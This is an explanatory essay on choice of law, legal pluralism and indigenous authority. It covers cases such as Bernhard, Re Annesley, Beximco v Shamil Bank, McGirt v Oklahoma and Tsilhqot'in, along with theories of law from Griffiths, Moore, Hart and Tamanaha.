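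California's judges went further in *Bernhard* and adopted comparative impairment, which means applying the law of the state whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied. They chose California law because the state could hardly protect people on its roads if casinos that advertised to Californians escaped liability. Nevada would lose less, since it already made serving drunk customers a crime and only taverns that sought business from California would have to pay.

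The Supreme Court of California applied the same test in Offshore's case and chose Louisiana law. It noted that no California court had squarely allowed a claim like Offshore's, that most states that had considered such claims had rejected them, and that liability would undercut Louisiana's efforts to attract business. Offshore could also have insured itself against losing Kaylor.

The table shows which law governs Kaylor's injury under each method, assuming that Louisiana judges would assess the two states' interests as the California judges did.

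| Method | In a California court | In a Louisiana court |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the injury | Louisiana | Louisiana |
| Seat of the relationship, as Savigny's modern followers find it | Louisiana | Louisiana |
| Currie's interest analysis | California | Louisiana |
| Comparative impairment | Louisiana | Louisiana |

Judges can hardly decide how far each policy should extend without also deciding which is wiser, though supporters of comparative impairment insist that they do only the first. In *Offshore*, the judges gave California's statute less weight because it was "archaic and isolated", which sounds much like a judgment on its merits. Under that criterion, any legal system whose rules differ from its neighbours' would start at a disadvantage.

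However, the test has not always favoured the local party. Offshore was a Californian company and lost in a Californian court. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the plaintiff lived in California and had mesothelioma, allegedly from exposure to asbestos at an Oklahoma refinery in 1957. The Supreme Court of California applied an Oklahoma statute that barred such claims ten years after construction ended. A lower appeals court had used the same test on the same facts and chosen California law, because it thought the Oklahoma statute was mainly meant to protect Oklahoma companies and the company that designed the refinery's boiler was based in New York. A lawyer advising the plaintiff could not have been confident of either result.

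### When two systems refer a case to each other

A country's law includes its own choice-of-law rules, and these may send the case back. Lawyers call this renvoi. In *Re Annesley* (1926), an English court considered the will of a British woman who had lived in France for decades. English law let her leave her property to anyone, while French law reserved two-thirds of it for her children. The loop runs as follows:

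1. Under English choice-of-law rules, the law of her permanent home governs, so the judge turns to French law.
2. Under French choice-of-law rules, the law of her nationality governs, so he turns back to English law.
3. English law again includes the rule in step 1.

A judge who applied both countries' rules in full would never finish, even though neither rule is defective, so somebody has to decide where to stop. A legislature can order judges to read "French law" as French inheritance law alone, without the French choice-of-law rules. EU regulations on contracts and accidents exclude choice-of-law rules in the same way. French courts have traditionally accepted one reference back and then applied their own law. The judge in *Annesley* asked what a French court would do, concluded that it would end up applying French law, and applied French law too. This method works only if the foreign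 court uses a different one, because two courts that each try to copy the other never reach an answer.

Currie thought his approach would eliminate the problem. A judge who follows it turns to foreign law only after finding that the foreign state has an interest and her own has none, so she has no reason to consult that state's choice-of-law rules.

### Why the method needs a court

The method used depends on which state's courts hear the case. Around 2000, eleven American states still applied the law of the place of injury to accidents, three used interest analysis, three applied their own law, and most of the others weighed several factors. Federal courts don't belong to any state, but since *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) they have applied the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit when hearing disputes under state law.

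Reuter explains that a legal relationship, in Savigny's sense, consists of facts together with the legal rules that fit them. A judge therefore has to use some legal system's rules to classify the relationship before she can look for its seat. Judges mostly use the categories of their own law.

The choice of court can determine whether a party legally exists. Michaels recounts the case of Überseering, a company founded in the Netherlands that moved its headquarters to Germany. Some countries judge a company by the law of the place where it is registered, and others by the law of the place where it has its headquarters. Germany used the law of the headquarters, and Überseering had not been properly formed under German law, so it arguably could not sue in German courts. In 2002 the EU's top court required Germany to let it sue.

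Arbitrators have no state of their own, so the law has to give them a starting point. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, if the parties have not agreed on what should govern their dispute, the arbitrators use whichever choice-of-law rules they consider applicable. An AI agent asked to file a form in the homeowner's town has no such statute to rely on. It must pick a country whose choice-of-law rules it will follow before it can work out which law governs the form.

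### Agreeing on the connecting factor

Choice of law works best where states have agreed in advance which link to a country decides the governing law. The EU's Rome II regulation (2007), which covers accidents and most other wrongs, generally applies the law of the country where the direct damage occurred, regardless of where the careless act took place or its indirect consequences appeared. If both parties live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. Judges may depart from either rule when a case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

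Suppose Kaylor had worked for a Portuguese company and hurt his back at a factory in Austria. Judges in Lisbon and Vienna should both apply Austrian law, because the injury happened in Austria and the company's loss in Portugal is only an indirect consequence. The company would therefore gain little by choosing a court for the law it applies, and both sides can insure against Austrian liability beforehand. But France follows an older convention on road accidents that Germany never joined, so the law governing a crash can depend on which country's court hears the case.

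This success depends on everyone agreeing on Austria's borders. Even if North and South both adopted the nearly universal rule that land falls under the law of the place where it lies, their judges would still apply opposite laws to the homeowner's house.

### Unrecognised states and Sharia

Courts differ on whether they may apply the law of a state or government that their own country does not recognise. In 1920 an English judge refused to give effect to a Soviet decree nationalising a timber business, because Britain had not recognised the Soviet government. The appeal court reversed him the next year, after Britain had recognised that government. In 1933, however, New York's highest court gave effect to Soviet confiscations of oil property although the United States still did not recognise the Soviet government. It reasoned that judges could not pretend the confiscations had never happened.

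British courts and Parliament later found ways around the problem. Britain did not recognise East Germany, so in 1966 the House of Lords treated East Germany's acts as those of a body subordinate to the Soviet Union, which Britain did recognise. In 1991 Parliament instructed courts to accept companies formed under the law of an unrecognised territory if the territory has a settled court system. Parliament's approach was more candid than the fiction about East Germany, but it covers only companies.

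Many courts also refuse to let contracting parties choose a body of law that belongs to no state. The best-known example is the Court of Appeal's *Beximco Pharmaceuticals Ltd & Ors v Shamil Bank of Bahrain EC* (2004). Shamil, an Islamic bank, had advanced $30 million to two companies in the Beximco group in Bangladesh. The Quran prohibits interest, so the agreements took the form of sales, in which the bank bought goods and resold them to the customer at a higher price, to be paid later. English law was to govern the agreements, "subject to the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a".

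When the bank sued for almost $50 million, the companies argued that the sales were disguised loans at interest, and therefore void under Sharia. The judges ruled for the bank on three main grounds:

- The Rome Convention, the treaty on contracts then in force, let parties choose only the law of a country. The companies conceded this, and also conceded that a contract could not have two governing laws.
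- Parties may copy specific foreign rules into an English contract, such as named articles of the French civil code. A general reference to Sharia did not identify any rules to copy.
- Scholars disagree about how Sharia applies to banking, and it was improbable that the parties wanted an English court to settle the matter. The phrase simply described how the bank said it did business.

The companies' argument was unattractive because they had raised no religious objection until the bank sued. But the same treaty would have applied if the borrowers had been devout and had meant the clause sincerely. A more carefully drafted clause could have made particular rules on interest part of the contract, with English law still governing it. Paraguay is one of the few countries that go further, and since 2015 it has let parties to international contracts choose certain internationally accepted rules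 that no state made as the governing law.

English judges do apply Sharia when it is the law of a state. The Court of Appeal mentioned an earlier case in which the court had to consider it as Saudi Arabia's law of inheritance. Arbitrators have more freedom than judges, since the 1996 Act lets them decide by "other considerations" if the parties agree. The finance newsletter Opalesque reports that an English court relied on those words to accept Shia Sharia as the governing law of an arbitration in England. Parties can therefore have Sharia govern their contract in England if they take their disputes to an arbitrator.

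## What counts as law when several orders govern the same people

English judges will not let Sharia by itself govern a contract, but many people live under Sharia or other rules that belong to no country. *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences* (Tamanaha, 2023) reports that more than half of Islamic marriages in the United Kingdom have no civil registration. Islamic authorities regard these couples as married, but a British court has called such a marriage a "non-marriage". Conversely, a Muslim woman who gets a civil divorce but no Islamic one is single under state law, but she may not remarry according to a fatwa (a religious legal opinion) from the Islamic Council of Europe.

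Whether she lives under one legal order or two depends on what counts as law, and lawyers and anthropologists have given very different answers.

### Weak and strong pluralism

John Griffiths's article *What is Legal Pluralism?* (Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law, 1986) is the best-known attack on the idea that only states have law. Griffiths, a sociologist of law, called his target legal centralism, the view that all law comes from the state, that it should be the same for everyone, and that only state institutions should administer it.

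Some states let different groups follow different rules, for example by having judges apply Hindu family law to Hindus. Griffiths called this weak legal pluralism. He thought it was consistent with legal centralism, since the state still decided which rules were valid. Strong legal pluralism exists when one group lives under several legal orders that do not belong to a single system. Griffiths thought this was a fact about societies and that legal centralism kept lawyers from seeing it.

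British colonies had customary tribunals both inside and outside the colonial legal system. Tamanaha describes how colonial governments set up "Native Courts", in which local elites appointed by the British applied customary law unless it was repugnant to British values. But village elders and chiefs settled most disputes in informal tribunals outside the colonial system. A lawyer who read only the colony's statutes would have known about the Native Courts but not these tribunals. A World Bank report that Tamanaha cites found that customary systems outside the state still cover up to 90% of the population in parts of Africa.

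The two kinds of pluralism differ in whether they depend on state recognition. If the state repealed its statute on Hindu family law, its judges would stop applying that law, whereas the village tribunals did not rely on a statute. State recognition can also change a custom. Elders usually look for an outcome that will let the families go on living next to each other, and they adapt the norms to reach it. A state judge who applies the same norm turns it into a fixed rule under which one side wins. For this reason, scholars distinguish "judicial customary law" from "living" customary law.

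Griffiths's facts refute only part of legal centralism, however. They show that people follow rules the state did not make, but a centralist can accept that and still think the state should have final authority. Griffiths also needed a definition of law, because the facts alone can't show that the villagers' rules are law rather than, say, morality or good manners.

### The semi-autonomous social field

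In *Law and Social Change* (1973), the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore proposed studying what she called semi-autonomous social fields. Such a field can make its own rules and get people to comply with them, but rules and decisions from the surrounding society also affect it. It may be an organisation, such as a union, or just a set of people who regularly deal with each other.

One of her cases was the trade in expensive dresses in New York. Firms called jobbers designed the dresses, and contractors with workshops sewed them. A contract with the garment workers' union limited hours and fixed wages. Nobody could make a profit by following it exactly, because a design sold for only a short time and the workshops had to rush to meet demand. The union's agent therefore overlooked the extra hours, and the contractor gave the agent whiskey at Christmas and made the agent's wife dresses that sold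 for $300 each. Contractors gave similar presents to the jobber's production man, who decided which workshop got the work, and to the examiner who inspected the finished dresses.

No court would have ordered a contractor to give these presents, but a contractor who stopped would have gone out of business. State law still mattered, because the agent could trade his silence only if he had the power to enforce the contract. Moore did no fieldwork in the trade and relied largely on one informant, so the account is better evidence that such an arrangement can exist than that it was typical.

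Her other case came from her own fieldwork in 1968 and 1969 among the Chagga, who grow coffee and bananas on Mount Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. In 1963 the government abolished private ownership of land and converted freeholds into leases from the state. Most Chagga families stayed where they were and kept the same rights to use the land. Someone who wanted to sell an empty plot no longer owned the land, but he could put up a small building on it and sell the building.

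The Act did change things for families whose ancestors had borrowed land. By custom, these families gave the lending family beer or produce each year, and the lending family could take the land back if it paid for the trees and buildings. After 1963, borrowers began to demand that the lenders pay at once or give up their claim. The lenders rarely had the cash, so the borrowers kept the land. The legislators had wanted to stop estate owners from exploiting tenants and presumably never thought about these loans.

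Moore argues that the old arrangements survived because of the power of kin and neighbours. A father could decide whether to give his son a plot, and the son could not sue him for one. A man who fell out with his relatives might go to court with a good claim and find that his witnesses never turned up. The government organised every ten households into a cell of the ruling party, with a leader who was supposed to know about all births, deaths and quarrels, but the cells consisted of the same neighbours and relatives as before. *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa* (Moore, 2015) describes how, in 1993, thirty years after the Act, a dead man's kin, neighbours and creditors met to confirm who would get his property and to deal with his debts.

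### Where law ends

Griffiths defined law as the self-regulation of a semi-autonomous social field. By this definition, the contractor's Christmas whiskey is a legal duty, because the trade regulates itself partly through such presents. Families, tennis clubs and law firms also regulate themselves, so their rules would count as law too. In her widely read survey *Legal Pluralism* (1988), Sally Engle Merry asked, "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?"

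Tamanaha's *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* (2021) traces the problem to defining law by its function. If law is whatever keeps order in a group, then habit, affection, gossip and the hope of future favours all count as law. Griffiths accepted much of this and concluded that all social control is more or less legal. Paul Berman, a later pluralist, has found law in university tenure committees and in the way strangers wait in line.

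Accepting "law" as simply a broad word would defeat Griffiths's purpose. He wanted lawyers to take village tribunals as seriously as state courts, and they are unlikely to do so if the same argument applies to a bus queue. Such a broad definition also erases distinctions that the people involved rely on. A contractor knows the difference between a debt that a jobber must pay and a favour that the jobber would be foolish to refuse, and he uses his right to collect the debt when bargaining.

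Moore herself did not call the customs of the trade "law". She thought that scholars could group all binding rules together for some purposes, but that they often need to know who made a rule and who enforces it. According to *Beyond pluralism* (Pirie, 2022), Griffiths dismissed her distinction as a "lapse into legal centralism". He later changed his mind, and in 2006 he proposed that sociologists of law drop the word "law" from their theories and speak of "normative pluralism".

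Others kept the broad concept. The legal anthropologist Franz von Benda-Beckmann complained in *Who's Afraid of Legal Pluralism?* that the debate was too fixated on the link between law and the state. He used legal pluralism as what he called a sensitising concept, meant to make researchers notice parallel rules they might otherwise miss. That is a reasonable way to begin fieldwork, but it doesn't help someone who has already found several sets of rules and has to decide which to treat as law.

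### Officials who agree on what is valid

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart had offered a stricter test in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He thought a legal system combined primary rules, which tell people what to do, with secondary rules for identifying, changing and applying the primary ones. The most important secondary rule is the rule of recognition, by which officials identify valid law. In Britain it says, roughly, that whatever Parliament enacts is law. For a legal system to exist, two things have to be true:

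1. Officials share a rule of recognition and treat it as a standard that they all ought to follow.
2. Ordinary people generally obey the rules that are valid under it. They may do so for any reason, including fear.

States with working courts pass the test, and so does the canon law of the Catholic Church, which has a code, judges and a pope who can amend the code. The New York dress trade fails because nobody in it has the job of deciding which customs are valid. The Chagga lineages (groups of families descended from a common male ancestor) also seem to fail. Their senior officials had been gone for fifty years when Moore arrived, though the lineages still controlled most of the land.

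According to Tamanaha, Hart reached this result by taking state law as his model and then finding that customary and international law lacked its features. The criticism is fair, but it makes Hart sound more dismissive of international law than he was. He thought international law resembled state law in content and function but not in form.

Hart's test also counts too many things as law. A basketball league has a rulebook, a procedure for amending it and a panel that punishes players, and everyone involved agrees on where to find the valid rules. The legal scholar Marc Galanter, who built on Hart's account, accepted that universities, sports leagues and hospitals have law in this sense. Santi Romano, an Italian jurist writing a century ago, even included factories and criminal gangs. Joseph Raz, a philosopher who developed Hart's work, required a legal system to claim supreme authority in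 its society. That requirement would exclude the league, but also any village council that accepts the state's higher authority.

Pirie instead identifies law by its use of general rules and abstract categories. A village code that sets fines for different classes of injury would count as law whether or not a state backed it. The contractor's presents presumably would not, because they depend on unspoken understandings between people who know each other.

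### Law as what people call law

Brian Tamanaha was at first one of Griffiths's sharpest critics. His 1993 article on the "folly" of the social-scientific concept of legal pluralism persuaded many readers that he rejected legal pluralism altogether. In *Scientific Versus Folk Legal Pluralism* (2021) he apologised for the article, which he now finds "obnoxious in tone, overconfident, and less than fully informed", but said that readers had misunderstood it. He had objected only to scholars' attempts to define law by a feature common to all law. He had worked as an assistant attorney general in Yap, in Micronesia, where customary law often dealt with disputes better than the state did, and even in 1993 he was willing to call some customary institutions law.

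In *Understanding legal pluralism* he still blamed the difficulty of defining law for the failure of most theories of pluralism. His solution was to let the people concerned define it. He argued that state law is law because people collectively recognise it as law, and that the same is true of customary, religious and international law. These need not have any other feature in common. This avoids Griffiths's problem, since hardly anyone thinks of a queue or a Christmas present as law.

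Tamanaha's attempt to build a core concept of law on folk concepts has its own problems. William Twining, another theorist of legal pluralism, found their views quite similar when he reviewed Tamanaha's ideas in *A Post-Westphalian Conception of Law*, but he singled out this attempt as something to examine. Folk concepts differ between languages. The Indonesian word *adat*, for instance, covers ceremonies and manners as well as rules about inheritance, so a researcher who asks whether people recognise *adat* as law must first decide which parts to ask about.

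It is also unclear whose recognition counts. Tamanaha says that it need not come from the people subject to the law. Colonial law existed because the colonial power and its officials recognised it, even if the colonised population saw only force. But if a few officials can make their own orders law by treating them as law, the test is very easy to pass. Groups can also disagree about what counts as law. When a judge in New Zealand declared in 1877 that the Māori had no law, Māori communities carried on living under theirs. Tamanaha sides with the communities, as most people now would, but he needs a reason beyond the fact that a group recognised the rules, because the colonial judges were also a group and did not recognise them.

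### Choosing a court in a Minangkabau village

In *Forum Shopping and Shopping Forums* (1981), Keebet von Benda-Beckmann drew on fieldwork in a West Sumatran village to study how people make these choices in practice. The Minangkabau who live there are Muslims, but ancestral land passes from mothers to daughters under *adat*. People with a dispute could take it to the heads of their lineages, the village's *adat* council, other village officials, a religious court or a state court. She found that they engaged in forum shopping, choosing according to the result they hoped for, even when they had only a vague idea of what each forum would do.

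Suppose a man dies and leaves a rice field that he farmed for thirty years. His sister's children say it is ancestral land, which under *adat* belongs to their lineage. His own children say he bought it himself, which would give them a much stronger claim to inherit, especially under Islamic rules. The sister's children would probably start with the lineage heads, and the man's children with the religious court. Even if everyone knew all the rules, each side could find a forum likely to rule in its favor.

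Von Benda-Beckmann's more original finding was that the people who run the forums also choose among disputes. Village functionaries tried to attract disputes they expected to bring them political advantage and to keep away those that might threaten their position. A lineage head who settles a quarrel over land shows everyone that he is the person to see about land, but he may avoid hearing a quarrel between two families whose support he needs.

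Tamanaha is not very worried about forum shopping. He points out that it is rampant in the United States, and that courts and customary tribunals that serve people badly may lose influence when those people can go elsewhere. This competition helps only if forums compete by serving people well. The claimant usually picks the forum, so a forum seeking more cases has a reason to favour claimants over defendants. In the village von Benda-Beckmann studied, some functionaries wanted disputes for reasons that had little to do with the people who brought them.

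Forum shopping also makes it hard to know when a dispute is over. People in land cases often try the customary forum first and go to the state court if they lose. This favours whichever family can afford to keep going.

### The Tamil Tigers' courts

People can choose among forums only if nobody punishes them for their choice. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the Tamil Tigers) fought for a separate Tamil state in the north and east of Sri Lanka from the 1970s until the army defeated them in 2009. In the early 1990s they began to run their own police and courts. They adopted a penal code and a civil code in 1994, trained lawyers and judges, and created courts of appeal. The civil law drew on Thesavalamai, the customary law of the Tamils of Jaffna, which Sri Lanka's own courts also apply.

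Many residents used these courts for ordinary matters such as debts and land, and some reportedly found them quicker than the state's. But during the ceasefire that began in 2002, the US State Department reported that the Tigers had told Tamil civilians, under threat of force, to stop using the government's courts. It described the Tigers' judges as agents of the movement rather than an independent judiciary. The Tigers also conscripted children and killed Tamil rivals, so residents who lost a case had good reason to fear complaining.

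The courts nevertheless pass Hart's test fairly easily. Their judges agreed on which codes were valid and the population generally obeyed, which is enough even if people obeyed out of fear. The courts also pass Tamanaha's test, at least if recognition by the Tigers' own officials counts. This isn't necessarily a defect in either definition, since many states have ruled by terror and it would be odd to say that they had no law. But a working legal order doesn't show that the people under it accept it, and the number of cases its courts hear is weak evidence of acceptance when the alternative is dangerous.

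### When overlapping authorities are legitimate

In *Authorities* (2013), the legal philosopher Nicole Roughan starts from Raz's idea that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by deciding for themselves. A public health agency might meet this condition because it knows more about infections than most people do. Roughan adds that an authority needs proper standing to govern, which could come from the consent of those it governs or a fair procedure for choosing it.

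Her main addition is the claim that when authorities overlap, the legitimacy of each is relative, meaning that it depends partly on how that authority treats the others. Depending on the circumstances, an authority may have to cooperate with the others, coordinate its decisions with theirs or tolerate them. An authority that governs well but mistreats another legitimate authority loses some of its own claim to obedience.

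In the Minangkabau village, this would plausibly require the state court to check whether the *adat* council had already dealt with the rice field, and to overturn the council's decision only for a good reason. The council would send questions about whether a marriage was valid to the religious court. No forum would take a case to embarrass a rival or refuse one to protect an ally. The man's children could still appeal to a state judge, but they could not keep taking the same dispute to new forums until one agreed with them.

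The Tigers' courts would clearly fail the test of toleration, because they threatened people who went to another court. The Sri Lankan state would not automatically pass either, because its legitimacy in the Tamil areas would depend partly on how it treated any legitimate authority Tamils had of their own.

Roughan's account explains why a place can have two legitimate authorities at once, which is awkward for most theories of authority. It is much less useful for deciding a particular case. The state court and the council may each believe that the other is refusing to cooperate, and the theory provides no third body to decide between them. It also applies only to bodies with some claim to authority, so anyone applying it has to identify those bodies before asking how they should treat each other.

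### Counting legal orders

The number of legal orders depends on how law is defined. The table applies three definitions to cases from this section. The answers are approximate, particularly for the Chagga and for *adat*, which has titled officials but also covers many matters that no official decides.

| Order | Griffiths in 1986: it regulates itself | Hart: officials share a rule for identifying valid law | Tamanaha: people recognise it as law |
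|---|---|---|---|
| The Sri Lankan state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Tamil Tigers' courts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minangkabau *adat* | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Chagga lineages | Yes | No | Probably |
| A basketball league | Yes | Yes | No |
| The New York dress trade | Yes | No | No |

Hart and Tamanaha both count four of the six, but Hart includes the league and Tamanaha includes the lineages.

Suppose a foreign bank wants to lend money against a Chagga farm and asks its lawyers to identify everyone with legal authority over the land. By custom, a farmer who has to sell must offer the land to his brothers first. A lawyer who follows Tamanaha would probably treat this as customary law and consult the brothers. One who follows Griffiths's original definition would also consult them, but would struggle to justify leaving out the neighbours who drink beer with them. A lawyer who follows Hart would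 check only the state's land records. The brothers would then have no standing to object to the loan, and nobody would have considered the merits of their objection.

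## Indigenous authority over land and data

Courts in New Zealand, the United States and Canada now accept that indigenous nations had their own law before Europeans arrived. The nations and the governments still disagree about where indigenous authority now comes from.

On one account, the state delegates Indigenous authority over land and data by statute or treaty, so a tribal council has only the powers the state gave it. On another, this authority is inherent, because the nation governed itself before the state existed and keeps every power it has not given up or lost. Anyone who accepts inherent authority also accepts strong legal pluralism, since the validity of the nation's legal order then does not depend on the state.

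In 1978 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the Navajo Nation's power to punish its members came from Congress or was the Nation's own. Anthony Wheeler had pleaded guilty in a Navajo court to contributing to the delinquency of a minor, and federal prosecutors then charged him with statutory rape over the same incident. The US Constitution forbids one government to try a person twice for the same offence. If the Navajo Nation's power came from Congress, both prosecutions came from one government and the federal case had to stop. The justices held that the Navajo had never lost their original power to punish their own members, so the federal case could proceed.

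Whether authority is treated as delegated or inherent also matters when the documents do not mention a particular power. Under delegated authority, that power does not exist unless a statute grants it, but under inherent authority it continues until somebody shows that it ended. Inherent authority is not necessarily safer, however, since American courts let Congress take it away too.

### What the chiefs gave up at Waitangi

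Representatives of the British Crown and about 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, according to New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). British officials drafted it in English, and missionaries translated it. Nine copies went around the country, only one of them in English, and around 40 chiefs signed the English one (1News, *Te Tiriti*, 2024).

According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty*, the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ on what the chiefs gave up. In Article 1 of the English text, they cede sovereignty. In the Māori text, they give the Crown kāwanatanga, or governorship, a word Māori knew from its use for Pontius Pilate in the New Testament and for the governor of New South Wales. In Article 2 of the English text, the Queen guarantees Māori undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries.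 In the Māori text, she instead promises them rangatiratanga, the authority of chiefs, over their lands and taonga (treasured things).

A person can possess a forest under someone else's laws, but a chief with rangatiratanga makes the laws for it. Under the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Māori authority after 1840 is therefore whatever the Crown allows, while under the Māori text the chiefs keep the authority they already had, alongside a governor.

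In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, chose between these readings and concluded that the chiefs had not ceded sovereignty. Its summary, *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014), bases this conclusion on what the chiefs were told. Britain drafted and explained the treaty, so it was responsible for making its aims clear. Its representatives told the chiefs that the governor would control British subjects and that the chiefs would keep their independence. The Tribunal concluded that the chiefs had agreed to share authority on these terms. They and the governor were to be equals with different spheres of influence, and would negotiate case by case wherever the two populations mixed. The chiefs also agreed to land dealings with the Crown, and apparently to let it protect them from foreign threats and represent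 them abroad where necessary.

Some scholars reply that the Tribunal underestimates how much the chiefs conceded by accepting kāwanatanga. Its reading also leaves much to negotiation, because the two populations have since mixed almost everywhere. The Tribunal expressed no view on how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. New Zealand's courts treat Parliament's authority as settled, regardless of what happened in 1840.

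One iwi (tribe), Te Whānau a Apanui, found a way to settle its claims without resolving who is sovereign. In 2023 it and the previous government drafted a clause in which the iwi claims to be a sovereign nation and the Crown maintains that it has sovereignty over New Zealand (RNZ, 2025). Each could then sign without conceding the point. But Paul Goldsmith, the treaty negotiations minister in the next government, refused to agree to settlements that dispute whether the Crown is now sovereign (Gabel, 2025, *Government will not agree to Treaty settlements that dispute Crown's sovereignty*). The iwi's spokesperson, Rawiri Waititi, replied that Goldsmith was "only the minister for today" (1News, 2025, *'We are patient'*). By June 2026 Goldsmith was no longer ruling out future discussion of such clauses (Te Ao Māori News, 2026, *Goldsmith rejects claims Crown-Māori relations are worsening*).

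The clause would not have changed who collects taxes or runs the police. A government might still worry that a later court or UN body would cite its signature as an admission that the question is open. That concern justifies wording the clause carefully, but hardly delaying the return of land.

Much of the treaty's force in ordinary courts depends on clauses that Parliament has put into particular statutes. The government began a review to standardise, repeal or weaken these clauses. The Tribunal found that Cabinet had made its decisions in February 2026 without consulting Māori, and called the plan "a significant constitutional regression". Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects Tribunal call to halt Treaty Clause Review* (2026) reports that ministers intended to proceed, although they had run out of time to pass the changes before the election. Parliament can delete the clauses that lawyers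 rely on in court, even though a Māori claimant may believe that rangatiratanga is inherent.

### Who may prosecute whom in Oklahoma

In the 1830s the United States forced the Creek Nation out of Georgia and Alabama. It promised the Creeks a permanent home in what is now Oklahoma, where no state would ever govern them. An Oklahoma court later convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of serious sexual offences. McGirt argued that the state had no right to try him, because he was an Indian (the term in American statutes) and the crimes took place on the Creek reservation, on land that now includes most of Tulsa. Oklahoma replied that the reservation no longer existed.

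The Supreme Court sided with McGirt by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Congress created the reservation by treaty. Only Congress can end it, and it must clearly express its intention to do so.
2. In 1901 the Creeks agreed to divide their land into 160-acre parcels for individual members, who later sold many of them to outsiders. This changed who owned the land and not who governed it. The federal government likewise sold land to settlers across the West without losing sovereignty over it.
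3. No statute ended the reservation, so it still exists for the purposes of federal criminal law.

Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, thought Congress had ended the reservation by dismantling the Creek government piece by piece before Oklahoma became a state. He also warned that decades of convictions could be overturned.

Oklahoma had governed the area for more than a century, but the majority gave this no weight, much as the judges in the dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali put clear legal title ahead of actual administration. The Creeks' victory was incomplete because Gorsuch accepted a 1903 ruling that Congress may break its treaties with tribes. Congress could still abolish the reservation with one plain sentence in a statute.

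The Supreme Court took a narrower view of tribal land two years later. A state court had sentenced Victor Manuel Castro-Huerta, a non-Indian, to 35 years in prison for badly neglecting his five-year-old Cherokee stepdaughter in Tulsa. After *McGirt*, an appeals court threw out the conviction because it thought only the federal government could prosecute him. He accepted a seven-year sentence in a plea deal with federal prosecutors.

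In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the state could also prosecute Castro-Huerta. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, which can therefore prosecute crimes there unless federal law or the tribe's right to govern itself prevents it. He thought neither did. In *McGirt*, the state lost because Congress had never given it the power it claimed. Because Congress was silent in both cases, the result depended on which government the justices presumed had authority.

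Kavanaugh also had practical reasons. Oklahoma expected to hand more than 18,000 cases a year to federal and tribal prosecutors, and the Justice Department was opening only 22% and 31% of the felony cases it received in two of the state's federal districts. These figures are a good argument for changing the law, but Congress could have done that. The law professor Matthew Fletcher, in *In 5-4 ruling, court dramatically expands the power of states*, accused the majority of "wiping away centuries of tradition and practice". In the majority's defence, tribes generally cannot prosecute outsiders, so the state was not taking a case away from the Cherokee Nation.

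The table gives the rules on the reservations in eastern Oklahoma. It draws on a UNC School of Government guide to similar rules on Cherokee land in North Carolina.

| Defendant | Crime | Who may prosecute | Changes since *McGirt* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | Major crime, such as murder or rape | Federal government, and probably the tribe | None |
| Indian | Lesser crime against an Indian | Tribe | None |
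| Indian | Lesser crime against a non-Indian | Tribe, or federal government if the tribe has not punished it | None |
| Indian | Crime with no victim, such as drunk driving | Tribe, or federal government if the tribe has not punished it | In 2024 a state court let Tulsa prosecute members of other tribes. Tulsa agreed in 2025 to leave such cases to tribal prosecutors |
| Non-Indian | Crime against an Indian | Federal government, the state, and for some crimes the tribe | *Castro-Huerta* added the state. A 2022 statute let tribes prosecute more crimes, including violence against children |
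| Non-Indian | Crime against a non-Indian | State | None |

In Tulsa, which government has authority over a person can depend on tribal membership as well as location. Two men who start the same bar fight there can face different prosecutors because only one of them belongs to a tribe.

### Land with two owners

*Half Of Oklahoma Within Native American Reservation, Court Says* (Annenberg Classroom, 2020) points out that *McGirt* concerned jurisdiction, not land ownership. Homeowners in Tulsa kept their houses. Canadian courts have also had to decide questions of ownership.

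Britain made few treaties with the peoples of what is now British Columbia, so most of them never formally gave up their land. In *Delgamuukw* (1997), a case that the hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and the Wet'suwet'en brought, the Supreme Court of Canada explained what they may still have. Aboriginal title is a collective right to exclusive use of land. The nation decides what to do with it, provided that later generations can use it too, and may sell it only to the Crown. To prove title, a nation must show three things:

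1. Its ancestors occupied the land when Britain asserted sovereignty, which for British Columbia means 1846.
2. If it relies on its present occupation as evidence, there is continuity between then and now.
3. Its occupation in 1846 was exclusive.

This right comes from the nation's own earlier occupation, not from a grant. Yet the nation has to prove where its ancestors hunted in 1846, while the Crown does not have to show how asserting sovereignty gave it any right to the land.

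In *Tsilhqot'in* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada made the first declaration of Aboriginal title, over more than 1,700 square kilometres. British Columbia had argued that title covered only small sites that people used intensively. The court held that a semi-nomadic people could also have title to the wider areas where they regularly hunted, fished and trapped. Governments may override the title only if they consult the nation, have a compelling public purpose, and respect their duties to the nation.

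How much land a nation wins still depends heavily on how a judge reads old evidence. The Nuchatlaht, a nation of fewer than 200 people when they sued in 2017, claimed 201 square kilometres of Nootka Island and pointed to 8,386 trees that people had cut or stripped for bark. The trial judge thought the Nuchatlaht, who travelled by canoe, had mostly stayed near the shore, and gave them less than 12 square kilometres. In April 2026 an appeals court gave them the whole area they claimed. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court agreed in October to hear the province's appeal.

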